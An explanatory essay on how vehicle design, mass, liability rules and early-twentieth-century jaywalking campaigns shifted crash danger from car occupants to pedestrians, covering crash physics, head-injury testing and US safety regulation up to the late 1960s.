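# How car safety has shifted danger from vehicle occupants to other road users, and what this means for autonomous vehicles

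## How protecting people in a car can endanger people outside it

For most of the history of car safety, engineers and regulators judged it by what happened to drivers and passengers. They improved crashworthiness, a car's ability to limit injury in a crash, with front ends that crumple ahead of a rigid cabin, seat belts and airbags. They paid much less attention to people outside the car. Crandall, Bhalla and Madeley (2002), in *Designing road vehicles for pedestrian protection*, found that research had concentrated "almost exclusively" on the survival of vehicle occupants. Most efforts to protect pedestrians had gone into footbridges, public education and traffic rules rather than changes to the car.

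In the United States, annual deaths among passenger vehicle occupants fell from 32,225 in 2000 to 25,536 in 2020, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,739 to 6,516. These figures come from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024), a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Pedestrians and cyclists are called vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them.

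### Safety externalities

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than those who make it and isn't reflected in its price. Air pollution is the textbook example. A safety externality is a change in other people's risk of injury that a vehicle's maker or buyer neither pays for nor is paid for.

*Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) explains why people buy heavier cars than they would if they had to pay for the danger to others. A heavier car costs more to buy and run, and the buyer gets more protection in return. It also adds to the danger for anyone it hits, but the buyer doesn't pay for that. The law does little to make buyers pay afterwards, since the people who bear the extra risk have little recourse for compensation. Carmakers are in a similar position, because a softer hood costs money to design and the pedestrian whose head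 it would protect has no part in the sale. In *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, the legal scholar Gregory Shill doubts that better information would help much, arguing that even buyers who knew the risk to others would lack a sufficient incentive to act on it.

A safety feature causes a risk transfer when it lowers the risk to a car's occupants and raises the risk to people outside the car. Extra weight is the standard example. Using more than ten million police accident reports from eight US states, Anderson and Auffhammer estimated that the protection a heavier car gives its own occupants is about equal to the danger it adds for people in the car it hits. Other features provide an unequal benefit, lowering occupants' risk while leaving the risk to people outside about the same. A side airbag, for example, inflates inside the cabin and does not affect the safety of a pedestrian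 in the car's path. Both kinds of change raise the share of deaths that occur outside vehicles, so a rising share is not enough to show that a risk transfer has taken place.

Adding weight to an already heavy vehicle can also endanger people outside it while barely protecting its driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied pickups above the average vehicle weight of 4,000 pounds (about 1,800 kg) in *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025). An extra 500 pounds was associated with at most one fewer death among the pickups' drivers and seven more among drivers of the cars they hit, per million registered vehicle years.

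### Four routes outward

A vehicle's structure and shape, its mass, its driver's behaviour, and the rules about who must take care can all endanger people outside it.

Structure and shape largely determine a vehicle's aggressivity, which is how much harm its design does to the people it hits at a given speed. When two vehicles collide, the harm often comes from poor compatibility, a mismatch of mass, height or stiffness. Older SUVs and pickups had higher energy-absorbing structures than cars did. According to IIHS, this meant that in a collision the SUV or pickup bypassed the car's crumple zone and rode up over its hood. Carmakers began lowering those structures in 2009 under a voluntary agreement. Structure can also make a crash more likely. Heavier vehicles need thicker pillars beside the windshield, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2025), and thicker pillars enlarge the blind zone,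 the area that the driver cannot see directly. The effect is worst in turns, when the pillar may hide a person crossing the side street.

A driver's behaviour can change with the vehicle. People who feel better protected may drive faster or leave less room. Researchers call this risk compensation and have disputed its size since 1975. Seat height may also matter, even if it does not make drivers feel safer. Streetsblog USA reports that sitting higher off the ground alters drivers' sense of their own speed.

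Legal rules can shift danger to people outside a car without any change to the car itself. If the law makes pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way, the injured pedestrian bears the loss, and drivers and carmakers have less reason to prevent it. Economist Michelle White's *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* linked the spread of heavy vehicles to a failure of liability rules. Courts judge negligence by how someone drove, and choosing a heavy vehicle is not negligent in itself.

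Safety ratings can also contribute to this problem, though less obviously. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, point out that the main American frontal tests imitate a crash between two vehicles of equal weight, so buyers can't learn from the results what the car would do to a lighter one. They still think ratings should leave weight out. Giving credit for weight would describe occupants' risk more accurately, but it would also push buyers toward vehicles that endanger everyone else.

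### Mass: a car against a car, a car against a person

Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and a collision leaves the total unchanged. Suppose a 1,250 kg car and a 2,500 kg car meet head-on, each at 40 km/h, and lock together. Their closing speed is 80 km/h. After the impact the joined wreck moves at about 13 km/h in the direction the heavier car was going. The heavier car has slowed from 40 to 13, a change of about 27 km/h. The lighter one has gone from 40 km/h forwards to 13 km/h backwards, a change of about 53. In general, with V for the closing speed:

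change in speed of car 1 = V × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

In a crash, the people inside a car change velocity as much as the car does, within a fraction of a second. The larger the change, the larger the forces on their bodies.

If both cars had weighed 1,250 kg, each would have changed speed by 40 km/h. Doubling one car's mass reduces its own change in speed by about 13 km/h and increases the other car's by the same amount. If the other driver then buys a 2,500 kg car too, both changes return to 40 km/h. For this reason, economists describe the trend as an arms race, and Duong and Scott call it a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Consistent with this calculation, Anderson and Auffhammer found in crash data that collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer, on average, than collisions between two light ones.

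A vehicle's size matters separately from its mass. The IIHS statistician Sam Monfort explains in *Vehicle size and weight* that a longer front end has more distance to crumple before the crushing reaches the cabin. Larger vehicles are usually also heavier. In 2019, IIHS crashed a small Kia into a midsize Kia SUV and a Toyota minicar into a large Toyota. Both small cars did poorly, despite good ratings in the institute's standard tests of driver protection.

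When a car hits a pedestrian rather than another car, extra vehicle mass makes little difference to the pedestrian's change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian and carries them along without braking, the two end up moving together at 1,500/1,575 of the car's original speed, or about 95% (38.1 km/h). With a 2,500 kg car, the figure is about 97% (38.8 km/h). The extra tonne therefore adds less than 1 km/h to the pedestrian's change in speed.

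For a person on foot, the shape and stiffness of a vehicle's front matter more than its weight. Monfort told Streetsblog USA that, in the injury data, weight does not predict how badly pedestrians and cyclists are hurt, because any car already far outweighs them. Weight can appear to be the cause because heavier vehicles also tend to be taller and blunter. Kinetic energy does rise in proportion to mass, but accounts of heavy vehicles often draw the wrong conclusion from this. *Vehicle Weight Safety Study Academic Report* (Raifman, Griswold and colleagues, 2026) states that in a crash with a vulnerable road user the vehicle's energy passes entirely to the person. That is impossible, because a car that keeps 95% of its speed keeps about 91% of its kinetic energy. In this example, the energy that goes into deforming the person's body and the car's bodywork is about 4.4 kilojoules with the lighter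 car and 4.5 with the heavier.

### What happens when a car hits a pedestrian

When an ordinary car hits an adult at speed, the person goes up onto the car, and the car passes underneath. In the 1960s, most people assumed instead that a badly injured pedestrian had been "run over", and that no practical change to the car could have helped. *Vehicle design for pedestrian protection* (McLean, 2005) traces the first accurate description to a 1966 paper that McLean wrote with a colleague, Ryan, after investigating collisions in Adelaide.

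A pedestrian hit by a car is typically walking across its path, so the car strikes them from the side. The bumper hits the leg near the knee, and almost at once the front edge of the hood hits the thigh or pelvis. The legs now move with the car but the upper body doesn't, so the body pivots about the hood edge until the chest and head hit the hood or windshield. According to NHTSA, the head hits at 60 to 110% of the car's speed at first contact. The faster the car, the further back the head lands. Crandall and colleagues describe how the body wraps around the front of the car until both are travelling at the same speed. When the driver brakes, the car slows faster than the pedestrian, who slides off forwards and hits the road, often suffering further injuries.

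When a car hits a pedestrian, leg injuries are the most common, but head injuries cause most of the deaths. The severity of a head injury depends largely on where the head lands. The middle of the windshield gives way and usually causes minor to moderate injury, whereas the stiff frame around it can fracture a skull even at low speed. Bumper height similarly affects injury to the knee. A low bumper lets the thigh and shin rotate together as the body falls onto the car, while one that strikes above the knee strains the joint by turning the leg and upper body in opposite directions.

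All of this assumes that the car's front is low enough to hit a person below the centre of gravity, which is at about hip level in a standing adult. A taller front hits at or above that point, so the body has little to pivot over. The pelvis, torso or head takes the blow, and the person is thrown forward and down onto the road, where the vehicle may run over them. A small SUV that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute tested with a crash dummy fell between these two cases. *Influence of Vehicle Geometry* reports that the SUV's higher, blunter front pulled the legs underneath and delayed the wrapping motion, and that the pelvis struck the edge of the hood.

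Investigations of real crashes support this account. *Vehicle front-end geometry and in-depth pedestrian injury outcomes* (Monfort, Hu and Mueller, 2024) analysed 121 collisions and found that tall fronts did more damage to the torso and hip and tended to throw people forward. The pedestrian's height also matters, because a hood that hits a tall man at the hip can hit a child in the chest or head. Mueller, Monfort and Jermakian (2024) compared the height of the hood edge with the estimated hip and waist height of each pedestrian in 127 crashes, and found the largest share of chest, abdominal and spinal injuries where the edge was above the waist. *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (Mueller and Jermakian, 2026) examined Michigan crashes from 2015 to 2024 and traced head injuries from the tallest vehicles largely to the grille, headlights and hood edge,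 and those from lower vehicles mainly to the hood and windshield.

The shape and softness of the hood edge matter as well as its height, so designers can make even a tall vehicle somewhat less dangerous to the people it hits. *Effect of medium and tall hood leading edge vehicle front-end characteristics* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 306 computer simulations with human body models of three sizes. Torso injury was worst when the hood edge was level with the middle of the breastbone or slightly below it, and a rounder and softer edge reduced the injury. Impact speed mattered about as much as height, and it was the strongest predictor of injury in another set of 243 simulations, reported in *Effects of Vehicle Speed, Category, and Front-End Design on Full-Body Injury Risks*. These simulations don't measure how many deaths hood height accounts for on actual roads, which is a statistical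 question.

### The Head Injury Criterion and the space under the hood

To compare one hood with another, engineers fire a headform, a dummy head with accelerometers inside, at many points on the surface. They reduce each recording to a single number, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = the maximum, over all intervals from t₁ to t₂, of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

The Head Injury Criterion uses acceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds, and in pedestrian tests it is calculated over an interval of at most 15 milliseconds. A steady 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives a score of 100^2.5 × 0.01 = 1,000. Because of the exponent, a short, violent stop scores much higher than a longer, gentler one from the same speed. The criterion was derived from the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, which plots acceleration against the duration of the blow.

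NHTSA associates a HIC of 1,000 with an 11% risk of severe or worse brain injury, and a HIC of 1,700 with a 36% risk. These conversions are rough. *The Head Injury Criterion*, an explanatory note, cites estimates of 16 to 18% for life-threatening head injury at 1,000. HIC also does not measure how fast the head rotates, which can injure the brain. NHTSA considered rotational measures but judged HIC the best criterion available.

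The sheet metal of a hood is fairly yielding, so the main danger to a pedestrian's head comes from the engine and other hard parts beneath it. Suppose a head hits the hood at 35 km/h, the speed NHTSA uses to represent a 40 km/h crash, and slows at a constant rate. If it stops over 5 cm, it undergoes about 96 g, and the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is roughly 940. If it stops over 2.5 cm, it undergoes about 193 g, and the HIC is roughly 2,650. No real hood slows a head so evenly, and Crandall and colleagues recommend more than 10 cm of clearance between the hood and the hard parts below. The hood must also be stiff enough to keep the head from hitting the engine, but not so stiff that it stops the head too abruptly.

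Stylists and aerodynamicists like a low hood, and a low front carries a struck pedestrian up onto it. But a lower hood leaves less room above the engine to cushion the pedestrian's head. Some carmakers use an active hood, in which a sensor in the front of the car detects the impact and an actuator lifts the rear edge of the hood before the head hits it.

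## Making pedestrians responsible for their own safety, 1900 to 1935

In the early twentieth century, people in American cities walked in the street, crossed it wherever they liked and let their children play there. By 1930, most of them accepted that busy streets were for vehicles and that anyone who crossed between corners was a "jaywalker". Motorists forced many people off the roadway by driving fast, powerful cars, but much of the responsibility for preventing collisions also moved from drivers to pedestrians. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, gives the most detailed account of this change and argues that car dealers, motoring clubs and manufacturers organised it to protect their market.

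### Why the driver usually took the blame

Under judge-made common law, everyone had an equal right to the roadway, but judges expected more care from people who travelled in more dangerous ways. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton cites a 1913 decision in which New York's highest court called it "common knowledge" that a car's size and weight could make it "a most serious danger". Motorists were therefore mainly responsible for safety. In 1921, an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule requiring pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks.

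Juries could be harder on drivers than the law required. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) quotes a safety expert who said in 1923 that the average juror wanted "to make the automobile owner pay, irrespective of responsibility for the particular accident". Such verdicts reduced the safety externality by making car owners pay part of the cost of the injuries they caused.

Most newspapers and police officers also sided with pedestrians. The New York Times argued in 1920 that pedestrians had no legal or moral obligation to take "all possible care". But there were exceptions. A local paper quoted in Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed* complained about "jay walkers" in 1916 and credited careful drivers with the low number of accidents. Norton's remark to the University of Virginia (2006) that a collision with a pedestrian was "always the driver's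 fault" is therefore too strong.

Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. Annual totals from the period differ slightly. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, told the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926) that 23,900 people had died in 1925. The New Republic (1926) put the number killed "in or by automobiles" that year at more than 22,000, of whom 60% were pedestrians and 6,000 were children. By that count, about 13,000 pedestrians died, roughly twice as many as in 2020. Norton said in *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, that three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, but the notes to his 2007 paper give that figure only for cities.

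### The Cincinnati speed-governor vote

Authorities first tried to slow cars with speed limits. In 1906, the median state limit for city driving was 10 mph (16 km/h), but police could hardly enforce such limits. Many people instead called for governors, devices that would stop the engine from driving a car above a set speed.

In June 1922, a committee in Cincinnati announced a petition for a local ordinance requiring every car driven in the city to have a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 mph (40 km/h). The governor would carry a police seal, and tampering with it would be an offence. The proposal was an early attempt to protect people outside the car by regulating the car's design, and it addressed impact speed, one of the main influences on how badly a pedestrian is hurt.

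About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the city's population. The lawyer Eli Frankenstein chaired the committee, whose members included two railroad men, the president of a rubber company and a letter carrier. According to Cincinnati Magazine, the campaign's entire budget of $1,392.66 came from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge. In 1915, Pentlarge had hit a four-year-old boy who ran into the street, and the official ruling put the boy at fault. The committee's advertisements told voters that the ordinance might save their children's lives.

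The opposing campaign raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, about five times as much as the committee, and bought full-page advertisements while the committee bought quarter pages. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the ordinance, so the campaign had broader support than Norton suggests when he describes it as the work of terrified automotive interests. Realtors predicted that property values would fall, and Congressman Alfred Allen said the courts would refuse to enforce such an unreasonable law.

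Opponents also raised two practical objections. The first was that a governor acting on the engine would not slow a car coasting downhill in neutral, and Cincinnati is a hilly city. This was correct, although the device would still have limited speeds on level streets and uphill. The second was that visitors would need governors too, since the ordinance covered every car within the city limits. Opponents said it "builds a wall around the city". A national rule would have avoided this problem, but no federal agency then regulated how cars were built.

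In November 1923, voters rejected the ordinance by 92,427 to 14,012, with only 13% in favour. The petition had three times as many signatures as the ordinance had votes. Norton told 99% Invisible that he couldn't swear the signatures all came from real people. Some signers may also have changed their minds during the campaign, or may only have wanted the question on the ballot. The result does not show whether voters objected to slower cars or to this way of slowing them. In a survey published in 1926, two-thirds of the police chiefs who responded still wanted their cities to require governors, with an average suggested limit of about 35 mph.

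### Ridicule, news reports and school lessons

Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned fellow motorists in January 1920 that bad publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted to persuade city people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon", which would leave pedestrians responsible for their own safety. According to Norton, the Cincinnati petition convinced the rest of the trade. Until then, dealers and motoring clubs had usually supported local safety campaigns, even ones with parade floats that portrayed cars as demons. Afterwards the car interests, who called themselves "motordom", set out to change how the public explained accidents.

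Laws alone had not kept pedestrians out of the roadway. In Kansas City, women used their parasols to hit policemen who tried to control where they walked. Motoring clubs and safety campaigners found ridicule more effective. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a 1911 newspaper cartoon used "jay walkers" for people who got in the way of others on the sidewalk. Motorists were already using the word for pedestrians who got in the way of cars, and safety campaigns taught that meaning to the public. At Christmas time in 1913, a Santa Claus with a megaphone stood in Syracuse and shouted "jaywalker" at people who crossed carelessly. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids gave offenders cards explaining the word, and campaigners in New York distributed 600,000 similar cards in 1923.

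Many people resented this. The New York Times had called "jaywalker" a "truly shocking name" in 1915, and one couple in Michigan collected about 15 of the Scouts' cards by deliberately crossing in the wrong places. Critics tried and failed to popularise "jay driver". In 1924, a standard dictionary defined a jaywalker as someone who crosses a street "without observing the traffic regulations for pedestrians".

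That year the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, also began an accident news service. It gave newspapers blank forms on which reporters recorded the details of each crash. The chamber used the completed forms to assign blame, then sent statistics and safety advice to the papers. Before any forms had come back, George Graham, the car executive who proposed the service, announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

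By November 1924, the New York traffic magistrate Bruce Cobb was complaining that it had become "the fashion" to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents, and he suspected the industry's influence. Norton searched five major newspapers and found 124 articles using some form of "jaywalking" in 1924 alone, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion, but safety campaigns and new police rules would also have put the word in newspapers. Little evidence supported the accident figures. In 1926, Hoover told the national safety conference that "very little is known" about what causes a particular accident.

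By the late 1920s, the American Automobile Association (AAA), the national federation of motoring clubs, led the country in teaching safety to schoolchildren. The lessons relied partly on peer pressure. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 schoolchildren watched the trial of a twelve-year-old accused of jaywalking. A student jury convicted the child and imposed a week of washing blackboards.

### The Los Angeles ordinance of 1925

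Los Angeles turned the new view of the street into a law that other cities copied. In 1923, the Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the police to issue an order against jaywalking and posted 60 signs along Broadway (Norton, 2022, *L.A. invented jaywalking tickets to serve cars*). Pedestrians largely ignored them. Paul Hoffman, the country's most successful Studebaker dealer, wanted a more permanent measure. He led the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, which sounded like a public body but was a private association of businesses, mostly in the car trade. In July 1924, it hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to write a traffic ordinance.

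McClintock's draft stated that roadways, except at crosswalks and safety zones, were "primarily intended for the use of vehicles and street cars". In business districts, pedestrians could cross only at crosswalks. They had to obey signals, and where there were none, they could raise a hand to stop approaching cars. The Los Angeles Times noted that nobody used this right because "no pedestrian believed" drivers would stop.

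The Los Angeles city council passed the ordinance in late 1924, and Mayor George Cryer vetoed it. *L.A.’s deadly embrace of car-favoring traffic rules* (Ryan, 2025) reports that Cryer objected to the limits on pedestrians and to a provision letting drivers turn right at red lights, which would send cars into people who had just begun to cross. The council overrode the veto, and the law took effect on January 24, 1925. In the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about the law. Police made a few arrests but mostly blew their whistles at offenders and ordered them back to the curb in front of onlookers. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the campaign for the automobile club, considered "the ridicule of their fellow citizens" far more effective than any other method.

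It is unclear whether the ordinance made walking safer or more dangerous. In September 1925, the Los Angeles Times reported that drivers had killed more people in the roughly seven months since it took effect than in the same period a year earlier. Four months later, a Chicago Tribune headline announced that Los Angeles had cut its "motor toll". Neither reported comparison accounts for the growth in traffic. The ordinance did transfer a duty of care from drivers to pedestrians, but these figures can't show whether it also transferred physical danger.

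Hoffman told an audience in 1956 about his motive, saying "I claim no altruism whatsoever for that early interest," according to Norton (2024), in *The 100-Year Road to Car Dependency in the US*. A committee chaired by a Cadillac salesman adapted the ordinance into a Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance, which the Department of Commerce issued in 1928. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of it, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law. Hill (2025), in *Walk*, notes that the model left out the pedestrian's right to stop traffic with a raised hand.

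### Norton's explanation and its rivals

*What Are Streets For?*, the introduction to Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008), argues that Americans had to change their idea of what a street was for before engineers could rebuild cities around the car. In the contest over streets, parents and pedestrians wanted justice, the police wanted order, and traffic engineers wanted efficiency. Motordom, the organized car interests, could not win on any of these grounds, so from the mid-1920s it appealed to freedom, presenting low speed limits as oppression and driving as a choice that experts had no right to restrict. By 1930 its view had spread so widely that even people who jaywalked accepted that label for what they were doing.

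Other historians give more weight to popular demand. Scott Bottles, in a 1987 study of Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" to make room for cars. By 1924 the country already had 16 million cars, about one for every seven Americans. Norton replies that most city families still did not own one, and that Los Angeles never put its ordinance to a referendum, but concedes that favourable coverage of cars in the Los Angeles press may have reflected what readers thought. Norton also claims that motordom could not use democratic processes, because pedestrians far outnumbered drivers. The Cincinnati result counts against this, since motordom's side won 87% of the vote even though pedestrians were in the majority. The vote suggests that by 1923 many city people who didn't drive were unwilling to hold cars to 25 mph, though it doesn't show that they wanted to confine pedestrians, which was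 not on the ballot.

Officials also had their own reasons to control pedestrians. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Traffic Control* (1924) came out before the Los Angeles ordinance took effect. An AAA official chaired the committee, but it also included police officers, engineers, insurers, railway managers and a representative of parents and teachers. The committee recommended that city pedestrians be "instructed, urged and required" to keep to crossings. It also criticised drivers who blocked crosswalks or swung suddenly around corners, and traffic officers who seemed more interested in keeping vehicles moving than in protecting pedestrians. A wish for order could therefore have produced pedestrian rules without a campaign by car dealers. The two influences are harder to separate at the national level, because AAA and the carmakers' chamber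 helped to finance the conference, along with railways, insurers and the National Safety Council. Graham, who had proposed the accident news service, chaired the conference's public relations committee, which then steered preparations for the 1926 meeting.

Pedestrian rules were also older than the campaign. Minneapolis and Boston had them by 1910, though the police barely enforced them, and Kansas City enforced a jaywalking law from 1912. Competition for street space began even earlier, when cities let electric streetcars run along their streets before cars were common. Norton acknowledges the earlier rules, and he bases his argument on how the later ones spread and what they required of drivers. In 1917, Cincinnati restricted pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks, but the same ordinance limited cars to 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential areas. The 1924 committee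 wanted state law to bar cities from setting limits below 15 mph.

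## Safer interiors and unregulated exteriors, 1935 to 1981

By the mid-1930s, safety campaigns in the United States were trying to prevent crashes by changing how people drove and walked. A few doctors and engineers thought crashes would go on happening however well people behaved, so carmakers should design cars to limit the injuries. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired the faces of people who had hit dashboards, urged manufacturers to remove protruding knobs and handles. Chrysler recessed many of them on its 1937 models. Some legislators had noticed similar hazards on the outside of the car. From January 1939, California prohibited the sale of new cars with a radiator ornament that stuck out in front of the grille, a law later at issue in *Hatch v. Ford Motor Company* (1958). Over the next four decades, engineers and regulators concentrated on the inside of the car and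 did very little about the outside.

### Designing the car for the crash

Hugh DeHaven, an engineer, survived a mid-air collision while training as a pilot in 1917 and believed that his seat belt buckle had caused his internal injuries. He later studied people who had survived long falls, because a fall is a crash at a known speed. In a 1942 paper in War Medicine, he described a woman who fell 144 feet (44 m) onto a metal ventilator and crushed it by 12 to 18 inches. She broke several bones in her arms, then sat up and asked to go back to her room.

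If air resistance is ignored, the average deceleration on landing, in multiples of gravity, is the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. The woman therefore experienced roughly 100 to 150 g for two or three hundredths of a second. DeHaven concluded that structures could save many lives in aircraft and cars by spreading the force and lengthening the stop.

The same year, he started a crash injury project at Cornell University's medical college. It dealt first with aircraft and, from the early 1950s, with cars. DeHaven compared a vehicle to a packing case, which should stay shut, hold its contents in place and have padding wherever the contents might strike it. Cornell's crash records showed that car doors frequently burst open, and that people thrown out were several times as likely to die as those who stayed inside. The same physics applies to a pedestrian's head, but the packing-case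 approach protected only the people inside the car, and the Cornell researchers collected their data on those people.

The Air Force doctor John Stapp studied how much deceleration a firmly restrained person could survive, often using himself as the subject. In December 1954, a rocket sled in New Mexico carried him to 632 mph (1,017 km/h) and stopped in 1.4 seconds, decelerating at about 20 g on average and about 46 g at its peak. He lost his sight but recovered. By comparison, a car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and crumples by 60 cm decelerates at about 16 g on average. Stapp's tests suggested that many people were dying in crashes they could have survived with a good restraint and an intact space around them. He campaigned for seat belts in cars and in 1955 began an annual conference on car crashes.

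In the foreword to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader recalls that the Pentagon was losing more airmen on American highways than in the Korean War. The Pentagon spent about $5 million on research at Cornell, Harvard and elsewhere into how vehicles could protect their occupants. Frank Crandell, an engineer and vice president at the insurer Liberty Mutual, fitted a Chevrolet with seat belts, a padded dashboard, a collapsible steering column, stronger door latches and rollover bars, and the company circulated the technical data.

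Ford offered some of these ideas in its 1956 models. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub, which was less likely to injure the driver's chest. Buyers could pay extra for lap belts and padding on the dashboard and sun visors. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many executives concluded that safety did not sell. The sales figures are weak evidence for this, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955.

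The work of DeHaven, Stapp and Ford benefited car occupants more than other road users. If safer interiors also made drivers less careful, as an economist argued in 1975, that work may have put other road users in more danger.

### What Nader wrote about pedestrians

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* on November 30, 1965. Most of the book concerns dangers to people in cars, such as the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair and steering columns that speared drivers. But his chapter on styling also covers dangers to people outside them, and its best-known examples involve Cadillac tail fins. In one, a nine-year-old girl near Washington rode her bicycle into a parked car, and the collision threw her onto a fin, killing her.

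John Saylor, a legal researcher who has traced the history of federal pedestrian rules, said in Streetsblog's *Why Regulators Aren't Taming the U.S. Megacar Crisis* that these stories "almost read like urban legends". Court records show that such injuries happened. In 1955 a six-year-old in California lost an eye to the ornament of a parked Ford, and in 1960 a seven-year-old in Houston rode his bicycle into a parked Dodge and struck his head on its fin. Such cases can't show how often fins and ornaments caused serious injuries.

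Nader also drew on a study by Henry Wakeland, a former American Motors engineer, of about 230 consecutive pedestrian deaths in Manhattan in 1958 and early 1959. Wakeland found case after case in which an ornament, a headlight hood or a sharp edge had penetrated the victim's body. He also found that some bumpers tended to push adults down, making the car more likely to run over them. In the New York data that Nader cited, about a quarter of the fatal collisions occurred at less than 14 mph (23 km/h), so Nader argued that the car's shape as well as its speed must have contributed to the deaths. He complained that no industry engineer had ever presented a technical paper on collisions with pedestrians.

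Nader's later estimates were less careful. In a newspaper column, *Protecting Pedestrians from Sharp Edged Vehicles* (1977), he wrote that sharp ornamentation added to the injuries of "hundreds of thousands" of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists every year. A law review article, *The Automobile Manufacturer's Liability to Pedestrians for Exterior Design* (1973), reported that vehicles of all kinds injured about 150,000 pedestrians in 1971. Nader's figure also included cyclists and motorcyclists, but it could be right only if ornaments had worsened a very large share of all injuries. He also wrote that 13,000 pedestrians and cyclists died each year, whereas the law review article counted 11,450 deaths in 1971.

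Wakeland satirically proposed an "Automobile Stylists Keel-Hauling Test", named after an old naval punishment. Ropes tied to the stylist's wrists would pull him slowly across the surfaces of his own car. He would wear only light summer clothing and could stop the test whenever he wanted to correct the design.

### Two legal definitions of safety

General Motors hired a private detective to look for damaging information about Nader. A Senate subcommittee questioned the company's president about the investigation in March 1966, and the publicity helped the campaign for federal regulation. On September 9, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which allowed the federal government to set binding minimum rules for new vehicles, called the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). In 1970, NHTSA took over this work from an earlier federal bureau.

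The Act defined motor vehicle safety as vehicle performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of "death or injury to persons in the event accidents do occur". The definition thus adopted DeHaven's view that a vehicle should limit injury in a crash, and it did not restrict that protection to people inside the vehicle. It also included "nonoperational safety", which seems to cover injuries caused by a sharp fin on a parked car.

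In 1972, Congress used a narrower definition in the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act. The act required the government to give buyers information about the crashworthiness of cars, which it defined as the protection a vehicle "affords its passengers". It also provided for bumper standards, but their purpose was to reduce repair bills, even though the bumper is usually the first part of a car to strike a pedestrian.

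The second definition governed consumer information and left the first in force, so NHTSA could still set standards to protect the public. But the second definition influenced the ratings that buyers saw. In 1978 NHTSA began its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which rates new cars but cannot bar any from sale, and based the ratings on how well cars protected their occupants.

Two legal scholars attribute the neglect of pedestrians partly to the safety movement's outlook. Saylor argues that Nader's experience in consumer protection led campaigners to think of the victim as the buyer of a dangerous product. He also points to a clause in the 1966 Act requiring standards to be appropriate for each type of vehicle. The Senate committee wanted to preserve consumers' choice, and officials came to read the clause as preventing them from eliminating any type, however dangerous. According to The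 Regulatory Review's *Solving the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, Shill also blames the movement's emphasis on drivers, along with a long-standing policy of enabling car travel. These arguments can only partly explain the agency's priorities, because the first federal safety chief tried to regulate exteriors almost at once.

### Haddon and the sharp exterior

William Haddon was a physician and epidemiologist who treated injury as a public health problem. Before entering government, he compared the fronts of American cars with "the edges of swords, the points of spears" and other old weapons. He was in charge when the government issued its first vehicle standards. One of them, Standard 211, addressed a small part of the problem by prohibiting wheel nuts, wheel discs and hubcaps with projections that could injure pedestrians and cyclists.

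Nader dated this rule to 1972, but NHTSA later wrote in a letter that it had issued the rule, Standard 211, in late January 1967, to take effect on January 1, 1968. The Federal Register (1966), the government's official journal, had published the proposed initial standards on December 3. NHTSA also wrote that the rule came from a Swedish standard on exterior protrusions, and that it hoped eventually to absorb the rule into a complete standard for the outside of the car.

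Haddon's agency had already proposed a more general rule on December 28, 1967, which would have banned "decorative" protrusions that endangered pedestrians. This supports Nader's report that Haddon proposed a pedestrian standard that month. Nader also wrote that Haddon had sent the manufacturers a letter on December 21 describing real injuries that flatter exteriors could easily have avoided, and that the manufacturers had ignored it. According to Nader, Haddon raised the subject on a visit to Ford in 1968, and Henry Ford II "ridiculed and dismissed his comments".

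The evidence for the letter and the visit is Nader's account. He was a leading campaigner against the companies, wrote about nine years after the events, and got the date of Standard 211 wrong. But the letter is dated a week before the proposal was published, when Haddon would have had good reason to write. Haddon probably pressed the manufacturers on the subject, though the description of Ford's reaction needs more caution.

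Haddon and Wakeland collected evidence largely of individual injuries. A 1967 Pontiac GTO travelling at about 30 mph hit a 17-year-old, and a pointed structure above its right headlight matched a deep cut in his thigh. In another case, a hood ornament fatally penetrated a child's head. Designers could have removed either hazard without making the car less useful. Nader argued that banning such decoration could reduce a car's price, so cost was a poor reason for delay.

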